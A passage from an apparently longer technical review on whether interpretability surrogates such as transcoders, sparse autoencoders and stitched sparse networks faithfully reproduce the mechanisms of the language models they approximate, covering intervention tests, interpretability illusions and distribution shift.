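$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\; S_i(e_i(a^{d}_i))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\; D_i(r_i(a^{s}_i))\big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense network's output, $a^d_i$ and $a^s_i$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, $e_i$ and $r_i$ are the encoder and decoder there, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the remaining sparse and dense layers. The sparse network also trains on ordinary next-token prediction. Ideally, the loss would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, which allows 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues include only runs that switch networks once.

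In ordinary stitching, both networks are frozen, so a success is some evidence of how compatible they already were. With bridges, the sparse network's own weights change during training to make the translations work, so bridges are a way to build a compatible surrogate. Low divergence in the hybrid runs is therefore not evidence that dense and sparse networks naturally converge on the same representations.

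Gao and colleagues used the bridges to carry changes from the sparse network to the dense one. Both networks had four layers and processed Python code. In the sparse network, they found a channel that indicated whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the networks a double-quoted string and computed how this channel would change if the quotation mark were single. They then translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense network's activations. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

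A second test used a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon, as `while True` does and `return True` does not. Changing this channel made the dense network more likely to add a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

These results support the claim that a readable channel in the surrogate corresponds to a direction in the original that affects the output in the expected way. Gao and colleagues tested two channels, which they picked by hand in very small networks, and they call the work preliminary. The tests also don't show whether the dense network normally relies on those directions, because pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the network usually tracks quotation marks in some other way.

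## Surrogates that match outputs but compute them differently

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$. Its readout weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so its output is $x$. A hypothetical surrogate with the same hidden activations but readout weights $(1, 0, 0)$ would also output $x$. Because the two networks' activations are identical on every input, their CKA is 1.

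The surrogate matches the original's outputs but computes them differently. If someone sets the third activation to 5 while $x$ is 1, the original outputs 5 and the surrogate outputs 1. Anyone who used the surrogate to find out which of the original's neurons carries the answer would pick the wrong one, and comparing unmodified runs would not reveal the mistake.

### Replacing every MLP at once

The problem matters most for transcoders, because researchers draw explanations directly from their features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an early paper on the method, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

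Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the vector of feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the surrogate's approximation of the MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

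During training, every $x^\ell$ comes from the original network. When the transcoder replaces all the MLPs, $x^\ell$ comes from the surrogate's own earlier layers, errors included. Suppose each layer adds an error of length at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the error it receives by at most $L$. After $n$ layers the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

For 17 layers, the bound is $17\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$ and about $106\varepsilon$ if $L = 1.2$. Real errors partly cancel, so the bound overestimates the total, but it shows how small errors at each layer can add up to a different answer.

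The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. This surrogate chose the original model's top token on only half of the test prompts.

### Why the match on a single prompt is exact

To explain one particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected surrogate for that prompt alone. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls this a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one that runs on the transcoder's reconstructions alone. It takes three steps:

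1. Run the original on the prompt. Record the attention patterns, the factors that normalize the residual stream, and every MLP output $y^\ell$.
2. Compute the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ from the recorded activations, and store the error $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at each layer and position.
3. Run the surrogate with the recorded attention patterns and normalization factors, adding $e^\ell$ to each reconstruction.

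At the first MLP, the surrogate has the same input as the original, so $\hat y^\ell + e^\ell$ equals $y^\ell$ exactly. The next layer then also receives the right input, and so on up to the output. This is true regardless of the transcoder's quality. If a transcoder always output zero, $e^\ell$ would equal $y^\ell$ and the surrogate would still match the original exactly.

A more informative measure is how much of the output depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues trace the influences on an output backward through the surrogate and report the share that reaches the input tokens. For a prompt that the original network completed with "telephone", this share was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of features. The rest stops at error terms, which are unexplained because they have no inputs in the surrogate. In one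 case, the original refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. The surrogate's representation of the scrambled tokens was almost entirely error, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

Copying the attention patterns also hides steps. When asked which year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. In the surrogate, this answer traces back to the letter B in the question. The trace doesn't show how the network found the right option, because it did so through its attention, which the surrogate copied from the recorded run.

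### A transcoder that learns the wrong circuit

A transcoder can get a computation wrong, whereas an autoencoder's description of a state may be hard to read but need not be false. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic that describes itself as very preliminary, makes this distinction and gives an example. The original network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

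$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on such inputs recovered the two features per coordinate almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

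to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. It detects $p$ and writes out $p$. The features for the first three coordinates changed so that they no longer responded to $p$. The original has no special treatment for this input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original had not.

The sparsity penalty favors the memorized circuit because it needs only one active feature on $p$, while the correct circuit needs three. Olah found that memorizing features require both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the amount of repetition and the penalty's strength controls whether they form.

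A version with three coordinates and hand-picked weights shows the consequences. Inputs are limited to values between 0 and 1, so the original returns them unchanged. The surrogate has one feature that writes $(1,1,1)$ with strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. Three more features each write to one coordinate, with strengths such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$ for the first.

| Input | Original's output | Surrogate's output |
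|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the data consist of $(1,1,1)$ and inputs with at most one nonzero coordinate, the surrogate matches the original's outputs exactly on the data. It gives different outputs on the last two inputs, which are not in the data.

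The third row suggests a remedy. Near $(1,1,1)$, lowering one input should lower one output, but in the surrogate it lowers all three. The Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs is the identity for the original and all ones for the surrogate. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

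In the hand-picked example, the penalty at $(1,1,1)$ is 6 because each of the six wrong entries contributes 1. Computing full Jacobians would take a great deal of compute, and the right-hand side avoids it. If the entries of the vector $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}\|Mv\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(M^\top M) = \|M\|_F^2$ for any matrix $M$, so averaging $\|Mv\|^2$ over a few random vectors gives an estimate of $\|M\|_F^2$.

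The penalty removed the memorized feature in Olah's experiment, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also get around the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep derivatives but are barely active. A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable anyway. If the original spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will have one large component for that concept and perhaps nine small ones that are side effects, which a readable surrogate should leave out.

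### Skipping the intermediate steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step that the original model computes. Suppose one layer of a language model turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later layer turns "Texas" into the state capital, "Austin". A single cross-layer feature that detects "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both outputs would be right, and the sparsity penalty would be lower than with two active features, but the surrogate would not use "Texas" to compute "Austin".

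*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small network that computes a logical function and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties can favor this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behavior in real language models. When the true circuit is unknown, we cannot tell from such a disagreement which of the two is wrong.

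In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. This makes the explanation much shorter but removes a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original network has this loop, the shorter explanation misdescribes how it reaches "Denmark".

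The weight-sparse transformers described earlier face a similar objection, even though they involve no transcoder. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method used to extract small circuits produces unfaithful ones. It argues against simply looking for the smallest circuit that performs a task well.

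### Making the same change in both networks

An intervention test can catch these failures:

1. Run the original and the surrogate on the same input and record their activations.
2. Make the same change to one internal feature in both networks, and run the remaining layers.
3. In each network, subtract the recorded activations from the new ones. Call the resulting changes $\Delta_o$ for the original and $\Delta_s$ for the surrogate.
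4. Compare the changes at later layers and at the output.

The cosine between $\Delta_o$ and $\Delta_s$ shows whether they point the same way. The normalized error $\|\Delta_s-\Delta_o\|^2/\|\Delta_o\|^2$ also detects a difference in size. In the Dallas example, one would replace "Texas" with "California" after the first step. The original should then answer "Sacramento", while the surrogate would still answer "Austin". CKA could not reveal this difference because the activations are correct in the unmodified runs, and no number of ordinary prompts about Dallas could reveal it either.

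Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on the corrected, single-prompt surrogate, which has to agree with the original when nothing is changed. They changed upstream features, pushed activations along the directions that features read from, and added random vectors. One layer later, the resulting changes in the surrogate and the original had a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4, which is the error that two changes of equal length would have at that cosine. The discrepancies grew much larger in later layers. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the surrogate uses fixed normalization factors.

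Larger dictionaries improved the usual scores, reconstructing the activations better and matching the original's next token more often. But they did not improve the surrogate's responses to interventions. There were signs of slightly worse agreement with the original on the direction of the resulting changes, and the errors in their size were also worse.

On 20 prompts, they also compared the surrogate's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original. The rank correlation of 0.72 looks more encouraging, but some agreement is almost automatic. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one passes through fixed linear weights that the surrogate takes from the original. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word, then suppressing A will reduce B almost by construction,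 so only the effects on C and the word really test the surrogate.

A test on addition shows such knock-on effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95, and the surrogate suggested that it computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum on separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The results support separate paths but not a precise account of how the digits combine.

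These tests of specific circuits are also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, often pushed them to negative values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

### The dispute over misleading interventions

An intervention can have the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use what was changed. In the toy network with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and readout weights $(0, 2, 1)$, the output normally comes only from the third neuron. The first neuron also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero without intervention, but changing it would change the output.

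Researchers often intervene by copying the component of an activation along one direction from another input. If the activations are $h_A$ and $h_B$ and the direction is a unit vector $v$, copying from A into B gives

$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Let $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, a mixture of the first two neurons. Copying the component along $v$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the activations $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output $2\cdot2+1=5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, although neither neuron in the mixture normally carries the answer. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and copying along $v$ uses that variation to activate the normally dormant second neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

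They looked for it in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as Deshpande's experiment, where John gives something away and the network must name Mary as the recipient. They trained directions to make the network prefer "John", using distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when copied.

| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
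|---|---|---|
| All activations of one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights cancel | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, and a reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average. Copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while copying one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Removing the part of this direction that the output weights cancel eliminated most of the effect, even though that part does nothing by itself. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion. After further checks on the residual-stream direction's role in the network,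 they considered it faithful.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions will be common but see them as facts about the geometry of distributed representations. They consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the fall in the model's preference for the right name, because lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the preference by about 50% without visibly changing behavior. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure because several components often perform the same function, so three with an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

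Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. A direction trained this way may have learned only to return one particular answer. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to find where a network stores facts in general.

Their main technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the toy network, they remove the part of the third neuron's direction that the readout cancels, and find that only 20% of the effect remains. However, the copying formula requires a unit vector, and they don't rescale the shortened vector to unit length. Rescaling it restores the full effect, but it does the same for the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because a readout with a single output responds to only one direction. The toy network is therefore too simple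 to show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure what the two sides disagree about. They compare each learned direction with copying the whole activation vector, which involves no training. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two activation vectors and $w$ is the gradient of the output, then for small changes

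$$w^\top\Delta = (w^\top v)(v^\top\Delta) + w^\top(\Delta - vv^\top\Delta)$$

The left side is the effect of copying the whole vector. The first term on the right is the effect of copying only the direction $v$, and the second is the effect of copying the rest. Copying $v$ alone can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole vector only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

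In six small language models, directions trained with the usual distributed alignment search (DAS) objective had significantly larger effects than the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At one word of a film review, for example, copying the whole vector moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input would, while copying the learned direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector instead of maximizing their own, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect may therefore result more from how the direction was chosen than from the network.

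They acknowledge that this does not settle whether the excess is an illusion or evidence of hidden structure. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also exceeds the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%).

Interventions can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, then combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc. They measured such departures for DAS, sparse autoencoders and a method that adds average differences. Some departures are harmless because later layers cancel them, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive. Adding a term to the training loss kept DAS interventions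 closer to natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing their accuracy.

A mismatch between the surrogate and the original after an extreme change may therefore be unimportant, and a match after a learned change may be partly due to training. A safer first test, before testing single features, is to copy each network's whole activation vector for another real input into that same network. The two outputs should then change in the same way.

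### Matching hidden states during training

Training a surrogate to match the original's internal states throughout might prevent it from using different mechanisms. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which are probably the same if they must have the same memory contents after every step. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on every layer's activations will make the mechanisms match, but they say that even zero reconstruction error on the training data would not guarantee this.

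In distillation, or when someone converts a transformer into a cheaper architecture, a training loss of this kind would be

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \beta\sum_\ell \|M_\ell h_s^\ell - h_o^\ell\|^2$$

where $h_s^\ell$ and $h_o^\ell$ are the surrogate's and the original's hidden states, $M_\ell$ is a small trained map in case their widths differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The added term cannot lower the smallest KL divergence that the surrogate is able to reach on the training data, because minimizing KL divergence alone would reach that value too. It can still improve agreement in practice if it makes a good solution easier to find or helps on new inputs. It can also reduce agreement, if a small surrogate spends its capacity on details that barely affect the outputs.

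The end-to-end autoencoders for GPT-2 small provide a rough comparison. Matching activations at later layers mainly brought their internal computation closer to the original's and did not clearly reduce the added loss further.

Even perfect matching leaves some mechanisms undetermined. The two three-neuron networks have identical hidden states, and the "Dallas" feature produces the right state at both layers. To rule out such cases, training would have to compare how the surrogate and the original respond to the same internal change. Jacobian matching does this for very small changes within a single layer.

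## How the choice of inputs changes both measurements

CKA, reconstruction error and the rate of agreement are averages over a chosen set of inputs, so a surrogate can do well on one set and badly on another. Suppose the original network outputs the sign of $h_1+h_2$, and the surrogate keeps $h_1$ but sets $h_2$ to zero. On the inputs used to build the surrogate, $h_1$ is 10 or −10 and $h_2$ is 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. On new inputs, $h_2$ is 20 or −20 instead.

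| | Inputs used to build the surrogate | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99% | 20% |
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of outputs | 100% | 50% |

The problem in the second column can't be predicted from the first. Computing the internal scores on the new inputs might have revealed it, but surrogate A failed on the same inputs that gave it a nearly perfect CKA. So when a surrogate has a good score on one dataset and poor agreement on another, its score may be different on the second dataset, or the score may relate differently to the outputs there.

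### Bracket matching

Friedman and colleagues measured both internal similarity and functional agreement on several kinds of input. Their sentences contained 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 levels deep, and the network had to predict which bracket closes next. The network had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer roughly computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

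They simplified only the second layer's keys and queries, using activations from 1,000 training sentences to find the main directions or clusters. They then compared the surrogates with the original on separate test sets of 20,000 sentences each:

- Seen structures have the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as some training sentence, but different types of bracket. For example, `([])` and `{()}` share a structure.
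- Unseen structures have patterns that did not occur in training. Sentences of up to 32 tokens and longer ones formed separate sets.
- Deeper sentences nest brackets up to 20 levels deep.

The test counted only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners. The original was almost always correct on seen and unseen structures, and about 75% of the time on deeper sentences.

The internal measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' attention patterns, and the output measure was the share of identical predictions. A surrogate that kept four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for seen structures. It often disagreed with the original on unseen structures, and clustering produced a similar gap. The attention patterns also diverged more on sentences with unseen structures, so the internal measure showed the failure, but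 only on the inputs where the surrogate failed.

Anyone who relied on these surrogates would have underestimated how well the original generalizes. With eight dimensions, for example, the surrogate did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original generalized successfully. At shallower depths, both networks tended to make the same kind of error, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, but their errors no longer matched beyond depth 10.

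Another simplification, one-hot attention, had the opposite problem. It puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and requires no data to fit. This surrogate was faithful on every test set except the deeper sentences, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Its advantage was largest at high depths and where the original's strongest attention was already on the correct bracket. The original apparently made mistakes there because it also attended to other brackets, which one-hot attention prevents. A surrogate can therefore be a worse guide to the original because it generalizes better.

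In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues also tested the surrogates on fresh sentences from the same distribution as the training data. Nearly all of these sentences had unseen structures, because the number of possible structures grows so quickly with length, and the results were almost identical to those for long unseen structures. The sentences with seen structures were unusual because none was longer than 30 tokens. The gap on unseen structures therefore means that the surrogates failed on ordinary samples from the distribution used to build them, but looked faithful on a subset of short sentences. Any surrogate tested mainly on easy inputs could look more faithful than it is, even if the distribution never changes.

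### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison with four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in code. They trained the networks on about 200,000 Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one attention head at a time and counted agreement only on characters the original predicted correctly.

Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification, though each test compared only three trained networks. Java functions nested more deeply than those in training showed no clear gap. The paper suggests that in human-written code, unlike in the artificial sentences, other parts of the context also help predict a bracket's type.

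The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head that was especially important for these repeated names seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. When only 16 of this head's 64 dimensions were kept, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Averaging over all characters and heads would largely hide this failure.

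### Why discarded directions can matter elsewhere

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a direction with little variance on sentences up to 10 levels deep, which singular value decomposition would discard, may help to distinguish greater depths. In their plots of deeper sentences, brackets at different depths overlap more when only the directions fitted to shallower sentences are used, which is a hint of this. If so, adding deeper sentences to the fitting data should help.

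They also suggest that a feature may be weakly represented everywhere but still matter, like $h_2$ in surrogate A, though easy inputs may not require it. The most prominent directions in the bracket network encode coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. On unseen structures, the surrogates usually attended to a position that was wrong by an even number of places, as expected if they had kept this information but lost the exact depth. The result for fresh sentences favors this explanation, because those sentences came from the same distribution as the fitting data. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

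Unfamiliar inputs can still produce familiar activations. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when they used a familiar verb in new combinations. Earlier work had found that networks that generalize well on this task represent that verb much like the others, so the directions fitted to the other verbs presumably cover it too. Longer command sequences, however, produced a small but consistent gap.

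Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, calculate how much reconstruction suffers when the main directions change. Let $M=\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the original activations on the new inputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$. If one may keep only $r$ directions, the best choice is the top $r$ eigenvectors of $M$. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto these eigenvectors, $\Pi_s$ the projection onto the surrogate's own $r$ main directions, and $\Delta=\|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_s\|_F$ the distance between them. The extra squared error $E$ from using the surrogate's directions then satisfies

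$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; E \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

In the example at the start of this section, the second moments on the new inputs are 100 for $h_1$ and 400 for $h_2$. The surrogate keeps $h_1$ when it should keep $h_2$, so $\Delta^2=2$. Its loss is 400, the best choice would give a loss of 100, and both bounds equal the difference, 300.

These bounds concern reconstruction, not outputs. Lim and colleagues connect the two by assuming a Lipschitz constant for the loss, which again gives only an upper limit on how much the loss can increase.

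An experiment by Lim and colleagues shows that fixing the geometry is not enough to make the top features explain the output. They rotated the dictionary of a GPT-2 transcoder so that its main directions matched those of the new text, which reduced $\Delta$ from 7.63 to 0. They also measured the drop in the target token's score from removing the 32 most important features, relative to the drop from removing all features. This ratio should be high if the top features explain the output, but the rotation lowered it from 0.74 to 0.44. The encoder still produced the old feature activations, which no longer fitted the rotated directions well. When they also refitted the dictionary to about 2,000 activations from the new text, the ratio rose to 0.96, although $\Delta$ went back up to 1.59.

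### Sparse surrogates on unfamiliar text

Tests of language models also show that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be much worse on unfamiliar text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance on similar text, but only 57% on chemistry texts, 46% on Russian and 35% on Japanese. A public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B explained less of the variance on the same web text (67%) but much more on Russian (66%).

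To repair such failures, Koriagin and colleagues trained a small second autoencoder on the first one's errors in each domain and added its output to the first one's reconstruction. Comparing the results before and after this repair shows how the internal score and the loss after splicing move together on the same text:

| Network and text | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Fall in loss |
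|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.168 |
| Qwen, Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 2.656 |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.185 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.213 |
| Llama, Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 | 0.127 |
| Llama, UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.110 |

Both measurements improved in all six cases, but the size of one improvement relative to the other varied widely. For Qwen, each additional percentage point of variance explained lowered the loss by about 0.012 on chemistry texts and 0.098 on Russian, about eight times as much. A formula for predicting loss from variance explained would therefore be badly wrong for Russian if it were fitted on chemistry texts.

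The experiments by Lim and colleagues allow a similar comparison between kinds of text. They took transcoders and autoencoders trained on ordinary web text and applied them, without any adaptation, to newer web pages, to financial filings and to prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. Each cell below gives the distance $\Delta$, which can be at most 11.31 here, followed by the size of the change in loss after splicing:

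| Surrogate | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 6.17 / 0.028 | 9.79 / 0.020 | 9.97 / 0.047 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 8.72 / 0.028 | 10.75 / 0.030 | 10.46 / 0.035 |
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 9.75 / 0.019 | 10.98 / 0.009 | 10.95 / 0.041 |
| Pythia-1.4B autoencoder | 10.20 / 0.022 | 11.10 / 0.017 | 11.03 / 0.025 |

Judging by $\Delta$, all four surrogates should do worse on financial filings than on newer web pages, but three of them changed the loss less on the filings. The filings and the misleading prompts had almost the same $\Delta$, yet the prompts always changed the loss more, by a factor of more than four for the GPT-2 autoencoder. Part of the mismatch may arise because some texts are easier to predict than others. Lim and colleagues measured the loss only at the last token of each prompt. They also give no figures for familiar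 text, so it is unclear how much of each change is due to the shift to unfamiliar text.

The text used for training affects how well a surrogate transfers. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders either on one of two web collections or on text generated by the language model itself, then tested them on five datasets. The autoencoders trained on web text were less stable across datasets in both reconstruction and the change in loss. Cho and colleagues think that web text can include material the model never learned to handle, and that autoencoders trained on it may learn features that misrepresent the model.

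*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on an autoencoder's sparse features generalized better to unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on the image model's original representation. However, this result involves a refitted readout, and a surrogate that is more accurate than the original must disagree with it on some inputs, as one-hot attention did. The kind of unfamiliar input also matters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against treating success on artificial inputs far from the data as evidence about new classes of real images.

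### Whether similarity scores carry over between datasets

CKA can rank networks differently on different datasets, so one dataset may not be enough to choose between them. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the lists of scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average, scores on one dataset account for a little over half the variance in scores on another.

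The models' training objective affected this consistency more than their architecture or size. Similarity scores were most consistent across datasets when both models had been trained without labels, and least consistent when one had been trained on class labels and the other on images paired with text. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave rankings unlike those from most other datasets, and the supervised models had similar representations on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet.

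CKA scores varied less between datasets for model pairs with a very high or very low average than for pairs in the middle. This may not hold for surrogates, even though their scores are often close to 1, because none of these 64 models was trained to resemble another on a particular dataset. A surrogate's score on the data used to fit it is likely to overstate its similarity to the original on other data, and this study does not measure that effect.

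Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with differences in the accuracy of linear probes. On most datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of models had low CKA even though both models were highly accurate. They suggest that varied photographs with informative backgrounds allow several successful strategies, whereas distinguishing species of flower requires particular features. The relationship between CKA and behavior can therefore change from dataset to dataset, even when one measures both on the same inputs.

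CKA depends partly on how similar the inputs are to each other. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will give them similar activations, which raises CKA between networks that may have little else in common. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects CKA for this similarity and repeats the kind of test in which Ding and colleagues found almost no correlation between CKA and accuracy on corrupted photographs. The corrected score tracked differences in accuracy better than ordinary CKA did for every type of corruption.

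An average over a test set can hide low similarity on a few unfamiliar inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores each input separately and reports that, when 10% of the test images were altered, the altered images had lower similarity between networks than the untouched ones. An overall agreement rate can hide disagreement on unfamiliar inputs in the same way. If a surrogate agrees with the original on 99.9% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and only 1% of the test set is unfamiliar, its overall agreement is still 99.4%.
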